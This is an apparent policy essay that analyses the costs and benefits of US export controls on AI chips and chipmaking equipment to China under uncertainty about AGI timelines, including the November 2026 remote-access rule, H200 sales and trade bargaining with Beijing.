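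Why catching up is easy also matters. Writing about a future with superintelligence, Sullivan and Feldman say that chip controls become essentially useless if China has good chips of its own. If China keeps up through distillation or theft instead, the controls can still buy time. The same reasoning should hold without superintelligence, and the evidence from 2026 points to distillation much more than to Chinese chips.

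One awkward feature of the framework, which its authors acknowledge, is that American policy partly determines how hard it is to catch up. Export controls are their main example. A government therefore can't first find out which future it is in and then choose its controls, because lifting them would help to bring about the futures in which they are useless.

### A lag that lasts

China's lag in compute doesn't depend on AGI. It doesn't have to shrink as long as the American frontier keeps advancing, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. So this benefit may not diminish at all this decade.

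It would erode if AI stalled, though. Companies would have less reason to buy more chips every year, and China's share would rise without any breakthrough of its own. If MacCarthy's premise of a plateau had been right, the plateau would have weakened the controls in this way too. Nvidia's accounts show no sign of a slowdown. The company reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier.

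A lag by itself, however, is not worth much. The controls have probably put Chinese models two to five months further behind than they would otherwise have been. MacCarthy cites the analysts Paul Kedrosky and Mary Meeker, who think the leading models have become commodities that customers choose by price and ease of use. If that is even roughly true, a few months' lead wins few customers. The lag matters mostly because it affects how long the other benefits last.

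### Fewer chips for running AI

A country with fewer chips can run fewer AI agents at once. Suppose one H100-equivalent can run ten agents and each country uses half its compute for inference. China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would then run about 23 million agents, and the United States, with seven times as much compute, would run about 160 million. The number of agents per chip is invented, but the ratio between the two countries doesn't depend on it.

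Weaker chips also make each agent more expensive. FDD (2025) points out that Chinese companies need more chips, more power and larger data centres to match American companies' performance, which makes it harder for them to compete on cost. But MacCarthy reports that Zhipu's model is dramatically cheaper than comparable American models. Both can be true if Zhipu earns less on each customer or if its model needs less computing.

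Until November 2026 Chinese companies could get around much of the shortage by renting chips abroad. If the remote-access rule stops that supply from growing, China will have about a fifth less compute at the end of 2027 than the Institute for Progress had forecast. Beijing also contributed to the shortage by leaving some 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and supporters of the controls cannot claim credit for that part.

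This benefit probably erodes faster than the lag in compute. Huawei's chips are best at inference, and running a model of a given ability takes less compute every year. If the compute required halves each year while China's supply grows 1.5-fold, China can do three times as much of the same work as the year before. Chatham House adds that small models, which don't need the best chips, become more valuable as people find specific uses for them. A shortage that prevents the use of AI for ordinary office work in 2026 may affect only the most demanding uses by 2029.

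Whether this shortage benefits the United States is also less clear than it seems. If AI is an ordinary technology, China loses when one of its hospitals can't afford to run it, but the United States doesn't gain. The Cairo Review complains that the designers of the controls almost never acknowledge what advanced AI could do for health care and climate science, in China or elsewhere. The United States benefits only where Chinese AI would have competed with American firms or strengthened the Chinese state against it.

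### Military use

Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to hack governments and companies and to strengthen the People's Liberation Army. The Cairo Review replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. Both claims can be true, because an army can use a model that a civilian company has published.

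The more serious difficulty is that an army doesn't need many chips. One per cent of China's compute is 46,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger. Beijing can give the army priority, so a national shortage would affect it last. A large military simulation or a fleet of AI-guided drones could need more, but the government could easily reserve even 5%.

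Closing off access to rented chips probably does even less. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that military-linked Chinese firms would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud, and few seem likely to. The remote-access rule may still keep these firms from benefiting indirectly from models that civilian companies train on rented chips.

Even without a decisive period, the controls mean that China's military gets good models a few months later than it otherwise would. That could matter in cyber operations, but much less for weapons that take years to build. The delay should last as long as Chinese models lag, but little public evidence shows that the controls have slowed any particular Chinese weapon. People who support the controls mainly for military reasons are relying on a plausible effect whose size nobody has measured.

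### Selling AI infrastructure abroad

A shortage at home leaves China with fewer chips to sell abroad. This may be the best remaining reason for the controls, because temporary sales can have lasting effects. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the American and Chinese governments both trying to build other countries' AI systems. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, Washington aimed to export American chips, data storage and models as a package. For years, China has brokered agreements to build data centres in countries such as Chile and Peru and to install Huawei's networks across Latin America.

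Countries find it expensive to replace a system once their infrastructure depends on it. Suppose a government chooses an AI supplier in 2027 and keeps it for ten years. If Huawei has no chips to offer in 2027, it loses that customer until 2037, even if its shortage ends in 2028. A year of Chinese chip shortage therefore helps the United States much more while many countries are choosing suppliers than it would after they have chosen.

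The shortage may not last long. In spring 2026 bulk orders from Chinese companies pushed up the price of Huawei's chips, and the company had few to spare for export as a result. But in October 2025 Phenomenal World had reported that many new Chinese data centres were underused and that officials feared a glut. If Chinese demand weakened again, Huawei would have spare chips and a strong reason to sell them abroad.

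Chip controls also affect only part of what China exports. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models became popular in other countries in 2025, and foreign customers can run them on American chips. This benefits Nvidia but not American model developers.

The controls can also hinder American exports. In its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States is committed to promoting the global adoption of its technology. Yet the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five promising markets, including Brazil, where Huawei already has a foothold. This comes close to breaking Sullivan and Feldman's condition that controls should not hinder deployment abroad.

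### More chips for American buyers

While chips are scarce, the chips that China can't buy go to someone else. If other buyers took them in proportion to the compute they already have, Americans would get about four out of five, based on Epoch AI's figures.

The January 2026 rule was meant to keep this benefit while allowing some sales. It required exporters to certify that the sales would not reduce supply to American buyers. That is difficult to check, because an H200 needs some of the same scarce manufacturing and memory as newer chips. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong were a loss for both countries, because they used some of this capacity and neither country could run them. They represented 2% to 3% of the computing power Nvidia was expected to ship in 2026.

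This benefit will end before any of the others because it lasts only until Nvidia can fill its orders, whether or not China has caught up. It also depends on American buyers being able to use the extra chips. CNAS warned in July 2025 that permitting rules and other regulations could leave large American data centres short of electricity.

### Lost sales and the research they would fund

During the shortage, Nvidia loses very little by not selling to China. Its revenue rose from $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 to $115.8 billion in the next one. Licensed sales of Hopper products to China came to $2.4 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That is about 2% of the later quarter's revenue and about an eighth of the increase between the two quarters.

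The company then stopped those shipments and still expected revenue to rise. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter as $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, with no data-centre computing revenue from China. The 3% margin, $3.9 billion, is more than Nvidia's total sales under the Chinese licences in the previous quarter. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to want to reassure regulators. If so, the company thought good relations with Washington were worth more than 2% of its revenue.

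But Nvidia sold that $2.4 billion while the United States banned its best chips and Beijing restricted the rest. It might have sold far more without the American controls. Suppose Chinese customers would have added 10% to Nvidia's revenue. At the forecast rate of $130 billion a quarter, that would be $52 billion a year, or about $37 billion in gross profit at the margin Nvidia expects. Nvidia loses that whole amount only if it has chips to spare. If it is already selling everything it can make, Chinese orders would mostly replace other customers' orders, and Nvidia loses only the extra amount Chinese customers would have paid for the same chips.

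Two common arguments, that the controls get American buyers more chips and that they lose Nvidia sales, cannot both hold in full at the same time. In a shortage, the controls get American buyers more chips, but Nvidia loses few sales. Nvidia loses many sales when supply is plentiful, but then the controls don't help American buyers.

Critics worry most about research. The Cairo Review puts the industry's costs at "hundreds of billions of dollars", without showing a calculation, and expects smaller research budgets to harm chip and equipment companies over the next decade. This is hard to believe for Nvidia, which in the quarter to October spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, sales and administration, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. At the same ratio of expenses to revenue, an extra $52 billion in annual sales would come with about $4 billion in extra operating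 expenses. Nvidia could pay for that with what it returns to shareholders in two weeks.

The worry is more reasonable for the other companies the Cairo Review names, such as Intel and the toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials, which earn smaller profits than Nvidia. Some of them sold chipmaking equipment to China rather than AI chips, so letting Nvidia sell there again would not help them.

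### A rival to Nvidia's software

The chip ban pushes developers towards Huawei's software, and the harm from this builds up over time. Nvidia can recover a lost sale when the rules change, but developers who have moved to Huawei's software may never move back. Their work also makes Huawei's chips easier to sell in other countries.

American officials have tried to prevent this by selling China weaker chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, argued in January 2026 that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", Financial Express reports. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said more bluntly in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, his remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's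 internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

That weakens the case for lifting the controls now, even for someone who thinks they were a mistake in 2022. Much of the harm has already happened, and Beijing will support Huawei's software whatever Washington does. The only harm that counts now is what another year of controls would add, which is probably less than the yearly average so far.

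### Friction with partners

The controls also use up goodwill, because they work only if other countries help. According to the Cairo Review, the United States drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and both still resist some of its demands.

The newest rule extends the problem to the owners of data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can newly require a licence if the operator changes how it uses them. A Malaysian company that bought its chips legally may therefore need Washington's permission to take on a large Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the bureau's claim that such rentals had been illegal since 2023 may surprise many companies in the region.

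Chatham House blames the controls' inconsistency at least as much as their strictness. Suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around Washington's reversals, and governments that once relied on American technology are now building "sovereign" AI systems. Nobody has quantified the loss of trust. But repealing the controls would be another sharp change, so a country that wanted to limit that loss might do best to choose a policy and keep it.

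### China's stake in Taiwan

One of the critics' two arguments about Taiwan survives if no decisive period is coming. The one that fails is the Cairo Review's warning that Beijing would act against the island if it thought American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made there. Beijing would not have that motive if AGI were not in prospect.

Ben Thompson's argument that China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan once it can't buy TSMC's chips still applies. The added risk of war could outweigh all the other costs of the controls combined. If a war would cost the United States $5 trillion, controls that raise the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point a year have an expected cost of $5 billion a year, rising to $50 billion if they raise it by a full point.

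Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, or whether the effect exists. China still has some stake in TSMC's factories, which make most American-designed chips. The Institute for Progress expected such chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. But Beijing itself reduced that stake when it turned away the H200, and a government that cared deeply about it would presumably have let the chips in. Thompson's argument therefore deserves modest weight, though a small change in the chance of a very destructive war can still matter more than Nvidia's sales.

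### From one bet to a yearly comparison

If no decisive period is coming, the value of the controls depends on how far ahead the United States is in each year, not just at one unknown date. It then makes sense to keep the controls for another year if that year's benefit outweighs the immediate harm plus any lasting harm from the extra year.

On the three paths described earlier, China would have 50% of America's compute without controls. This example uses invented figures. It assumes that each percentage point by which the controls hold China below that level is worth $1 billion a year to the United States, that each point above it costs the United States $1 billion a year, and that running the controls costs $10 billion a year. The table gives the net benefit, in billions of dollars, for single years with the controls in force.

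| Year | Effect fades to nothing | China overshoots and stops at 70% | Frontier keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | +30 | +24 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +24 |
| 8 | −10 | −10 | +24 |
| 12 | −10 | −30 | +24 |

If the effect fades to nothing, the government should lift the controls in year 6, when the benefit has fallen to $10 billion and only just covers the cost. By then it will have gained $105 billion in total. The government can make this decision without correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, but it does have to notice that the benefit has shrunk and act on it, which governments don't always do well.

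If China overshoots, lifting the controls in year 6 saves the $10 billion a year but doesn't remove the factories China built because of them. If its compute still follows the same path, the losses after year 8 use up the whole $105 billion by year 15. China's late gains matter to a bet on a decisive period only if the period comes late, but in a yearly comparison they are a certain loss, reduced only by discounting. So someone who doesn't expect a decisive period should care less about AGI forecasts and more about whether the controls speed up China's chip industry.

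The yearly cost will also change. In late 2026 the chip shortage means the controls cost Nvidia few sales, and Huawei has few chips to export, so even a modest benefit justifies them. If the shortage ends, the controls begin to cost Nvidia $37 billion a year in gross profit, and they hold China's share down by 34 points while the frontier is still moving, each point would have to be worth about $1.1 billion a year to cover that cost alone. The controls could therefore stop being worthwhile once Nvidia catches up with its orders, even if Huawei is as far behind as ever.

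Equipment controls would pass this test for longer than chip controls. They keep Huawei's output down, which nearly all the benefits depend on, and they give Chinese developers no new reason to abandon Nvidia's software. Their main commercial cost falls on toolmakers, which replaced their lost Chinese sales within a few quarters. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology and chips became plentiful, Washington would have good reason to allow more chip sales to China long before it had reason to allow sales of chipmaking equipment.

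## What should a government do if it cannot tell how near such a period is?

A government in this position should probably keep its controls on chipmaking equipment, strictly limit how many older chips companies can sell to China, and trade away only restrictions it can later restore. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than two decades, and experts are unlikely to agree soon. But the government can compare what it would lose if the period came earlier or later than it expected, and how much of each loss it could undo.

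The US government can keep its chip export controls as they are, tighten them, relax them, or trade them for concessions from China. Between September 2025 and November 2026, it did each of these with different parts of the controls.

### Mistakes that last

Keeping the controls has option value, the value of being able to choose later. Washington can lift a ban next year if AGI looks distant, but it can't recall H200s that Nvidia has already delivered or the models that Chinese developers have trained on them.

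A ban can have permanent effects too. If it leads Chinese companies to build factories and rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, both will remain after Washington lifts the ban. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, dismisses this worry because Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. But Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips until the controls stopped them.

Selling chips by mistake is most harmful if a decisive period begins within a few years, and banning them by mistake is most harmful if it begins much later or never. If China buys chips equal to 10% of America's compute, and American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, those chips will equal only about 0.3% of it four years later. But a factory that China builds because of a ban will keep making chips, and its owner can expand it.

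The table below gives invented losses for keeping the chip controls and for lifting them. "Near" means a decisive period begins while the controls would still be working.

| | Decisive period is near | Decisive period is not near |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls | 0 | 20 |
| Lift the controls | 100 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that a decisive period is near, keeping the controls has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *p*) and lifting them has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. If *p* is higher, the government should keep the controls. If keeping them by mistake also caused a loss of 100, the threshold would be 50%.

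The expert forecasts described earlier imply about a 23% chance of AGI before 2038. If AGI would start a decisive period and the controls would last until then, keeping them is the better choice as long as lifting them by mistake would do at least 3.3 times as much harm as keeping them by mistake. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are about equally harmful should lift the controls at that probability.

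The government might also learn more while it waits. Suppose that it will know in three years whether a decisive period is near, and that three years of unnecessary controls would cost 6 instead of 20. The lower cost alone would reduce the threshold from 17% to under 6%. But lifting the controls for three years is less dangerous than lifting them for good, because the government can ban sales again. If that reduced the loss from 100 to 30, the threshold would return to 17%.

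Option value therefore favours the controls only if three years of chip sales would be harder to undo than three years of controls. That is probably true in late 2026, because a renewed ban would take one to two and a half years to affect Chinese models, and much of the push towards Chinese chips has already happened.

### Tightening and relaxing, compared in 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how two opposite policies would change the compute gap. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies could rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies in 2030.

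| | China expands chip production slowly | China expands chip production quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17-fold | 5-fold |
| Transactional policy | 5-fold | 3-fold |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead however quickly Chinese production expands. Even if the critics are completely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production expand quickly instead of slowly, the lead in 2030 would be 5-fold under either policy. Before then, the United States would have a larger lead under strict enforcement, at 12-fold in 2027 compared with 7-fold under the transactional policy. The harm would come after 2030, because China would have a larger chip industry.

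These are one firm's projections, and Chinese production is hard to predict. Still, they suggest that tightening the controls is a poor choice mainly for someone who expects any decisive period to come well after 2030 and also thinks the controls greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers are divided. That could combine the drawbacks of both. Beijing would keep building its own industry because it couldn't rely on American supply, while Chinese developers would still get many American chips.

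### Keep the machines, sell the older chips?

The government can treat parts of the supply chain differently. China will probably need until the 2030s to replace ASML's lithography machines, but it already makes usable AI chips. Equipment controls are therefore likely to still be working whenever a decisive period begins, and lifting them by mistake would help Chinese chipmakers for many years. The case for keeping them is strong even if one is very unsure about AGI. Memory falls between lithography machines and AI chips. It limits Huawei's output in 2026, but Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly, so Washington should review the memory restriction sooner than the equipment controls.

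Restrictions on older chips are the most natural to relax. The usual proposal is to sell China chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's best, which would earn some revenue and keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software while America stayed ahead.

But a buyer can make up for older chips by buying more of them. On the measure that the US rules use, 2.3 H200s equal one Blackwell B200. The H200s take up more space and use more electricity, but China has plenty of electricity. "One or two generations behind" is also measured against Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's newest chip still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022, so an American chip two generations old can be the best one a Chinese company can buy.

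How much this matters depends on the number of chips. Suppose China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and the United States has seven times as many. Each H200 adds about one H100-equivalent.

| H200s sold to China | China's compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 7-fold |
| 200,000 | 4.8 | 6.7-fold |
| 1.1 million | 5.7 | 5.6-fold |
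| 3 million | 7.6 | 4.2-fold |

The second row is roughly the amount Beijing was reportedly willing to let in during the summer of 2026. The third is the amount ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, which says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned their applications without acting on them. The last is the number Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used in arguing against H200 exports.

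The objection therefore holds for sales of millions of chips, but not for a few hundred thousand. A limit on the number of chips sold matters more than a limit on their age, and the January 2026 rule has both. Under its 50% cap, Nvidia could sell China 3 million H200s only after shipping 6 million to American customers, and 6 million is about the total number of AI chips it was expected to ship worldwide in 2026. An exporter could get around a cap on each product by adding another product, but a cap on the total computing power sold would close that loophole.

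A small, capped sale does little harm, but it also does little to hold Huawei back while Huawei can sell every chip it makes.

### Should Washington spend its leverage while it lasts?

Washington should trade away a control that is losing value only if China's offer is worth more than the benefits of keeping it. Suppose lifting the control is worth 100 to China today, 60 in three years and 20 in six. If Washington is going to trade it at some point, it should do so today, while China would concede the most. But if six more years of the control would bring the United States benefits worth 150, Washington should refuse an offer of 100, even though it will never get a better one.

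The argument for trading controls away early therefore applies to those that benefit the United States little and that Beijing badly wants removed. Washington found one such control in 2025, but it was not a chip ban.

In June 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, weapons and many other products. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes the United States scaling back its own threats so that China would not cripple parts of the American economy.

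On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list. On 9 October China announced new export controls on rare earths and the permanent magnets made from them (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its new controls.

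China also agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) says this effectively removed some controls dating from 2023. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the summits of 2026 led to an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

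Washington got relief on minerals by giving up a rule that had been in force for six weeks, and it kept the chip controls. This could encourage both governments to adopt new restrictions just to have something to trade.

Washington got much less for relaxing chip sales. Its return on the H200 decision was revenue from a 25% tariff, which took effect on the same day as the new licensing rule, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would have been at most about $600 million. The companies in the trade pay it, so it costs the Chinese government nothing directly.

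The administration may have wanted continuing influence more than revenue. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* interprets conditional sales as an attempt to keep leverage by controlling access instead of denying it. Critics warn that American companies could end up financing the Chinese AI that replaces them. When Washington eased the controls earlier in 2025, some China hawks assumed it must be seeking concessions before trade talks, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

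The Busan exchange was even, because each government could restore its restriction if the other did. Exchanging chips for mineral licences would not be, because Beijing could stop issuing licences but Washington couldn't take the chips back. According to NDTV, China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026. Beijing could therefore threaten to restore the ban just after the remote-access rule came out.

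China's leverage can also lose value. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Sullivan wants the United States and its allies to find other suppliers of critical materials, which he compares to reducing the "high cards" in an opponent's hand. If they can do that faster than China can replace ASML, Washington gains by waiting and should not hurry to trade its equipment controls.

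### Chatham House's objection

Chatham House opposes using chips as a bargaining tool at all. It argues that smuggling, more efficient algorithms and increasingly useful small models all weaken America's control over AI. It also argues that the Biden and Trump administrations were both wrong to treat advanced chips as something to restrict or trade. It prefers several layers of control, agreed with allies. These could include limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on what users can ask advanced models to do, and checks on who uses them through the cloud.

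The point about weakening controls doesn't really support this conclusion, because if chips are becoming less important, that is a reason to trade them soon. The proposed layers would also weaken as China made more of its own chips, because Washington can limit a Chinese developer's training compute only while that developer relies on American hardware or on companies that obey American law.

Chatham House's argument about allies is more convincing. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment for security. They have less reason to agree if Washington drops its own restrictions in return for tariff revenue or farm purchases. Even a good deal on chips could therefore weaken the equipment controls, which are worth more.

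Farrell has similar doubts but reaches a different conclusion. He doesn't believe AGI is close, and he thinks Washington was wrong to assume it held all the advantages. But he thinks giving up the ones it has would be "much worse".

### Can Beijing trust access that Washington may revoke?

Beijing has good reasons not to. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules, but Washington effectively banned its sale to China in spring 2025, which ITIF estimates cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. Washington then allowed H20 sales again, approved the H200 and, in November 2026, restricted renting chips abroad. An analysis from Fudan University criticizes how the "small yard" of technologies the Biden administration said it would restrict kept expanding, as officials added chips, equipment, software and memory.

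A buyer who expects this to continue will pay much less for access. Suppose Washington offers five years of chip sales, with a 30% chance each year, including the first, that it withdraws the offer for good. China can then expect fewer than two years of sales. Even those sales are worth less than they seem, because Washington would be most likely to cut off supply in a crisis, when China needed the chips most.

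A president can't easily solve this problem. Trump has about two years left in office, and the bills before Congress in December 2026 would restrict sales further. A law that guaranteed access would be more credible, but it would also prevent Washington from reacting if a decisive period began.

Renting has the same difficulty to a greater degree. Under Rhodium Group's transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent compute from American cloud providers, which could cut them off within days. That is a big advantage over selling chips for a government unsure about AGI, although China would keep any models it had already trained. The risk of being cut off also gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Chinese companies might accept anyway, since they need compute now and their rivals would be renting it too, but Beijing has already shown with the H200 that it will overrule them.

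Beijing can trust a deal that leaves it able to retaliate. The Busan truce has lasted because both governments can still hurt each other, and neither has had to rely on the other's good faith. Such a deal can prevent new restrictions, but it probably can't get China to stop building its own chips.

### What the November 2026 rule is likely to add

The remote-access rule is an example of accepting drawbacks to keep a restriction working. Chinese companies were getting around the chip ban by renting chips abroad, and to stop them Washington took on more paperwork, more friction with Southeast Asian countries and the risk of Chinese retaliation.

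ChinaTalk estimates that the rule will delay China's compute by about six months, so China would reach in July the amount it would otherwise have had in January. The estimate covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the ones useful for training frontier models. Each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If the effect is proportional, a six-month delay requires stopping a bit more than half of the rented compute.

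The effect on models should be much smaller. If China's compute for frontier training would otherwise double every year, a six-month delay leaves it with about 30% less than it would have had. If each doubling of the compute gap adds 3.3 months to the American lead, the rule would add about 1.6 months, or 0.8 if China recovers half of that through distillation. For comparison, McGuire said in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint US–UK government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

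Individual companies could lose more time. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot now has about six months between major releases, and that this could grow to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with its operations. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the rule would mostly affect the long initial training runs behind flagship models, while defences against distillation would sooner affect the smaller updates between them.

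McGuire calls the rule real progress but sees a large gap in it. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, he predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia, because the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. He also expects smugglers to move to countries where chips don't yet need a licence. BIS can add more countries, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes, but it would be reacting to the smugglers' moves each time.

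The exemption for recommender systems could be just as important. DayOne owns the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting takes place. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which according to ChinaTalk is probably ByteDance, TikTok's parent. If BIS accepted that most of this computing is used only to recommend videos, much of it could continue.

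Much also depends on whether Washington enforces the rule. The announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, which Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, took as an attempt to signal that the rule would last. But he worried that Trump, who was about to meet Xi, seemed hardly aware of it.

The rule also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said it would slow Chinese AI companies but was "great news" for the chipmakers, who now have the whole Chinese market (Pak 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). They can't meet the demand yet, but Paul Triolo, now a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks that could begin to change in 2027. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term,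 but expects China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

An extra month or two of lead may be worth these costs to someone who expects a decisive period by 2028. It is worth less to someone who expects one in the late 2030s, by which time renting from abroad may no longer matter to China.

Washington will soon have evidence about how quickly the rule will lose its effect. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan looks at how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. If a company such as DeepSeek trains a competitive flagship model on Huawei's chips in 2027, restrictions on buying and renting Nvidia's chips will be much less valuable, and Washington should be more willing to relax or trade them. If the training runs keep failing, Washington has a reason to keep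 the restrictions longer.
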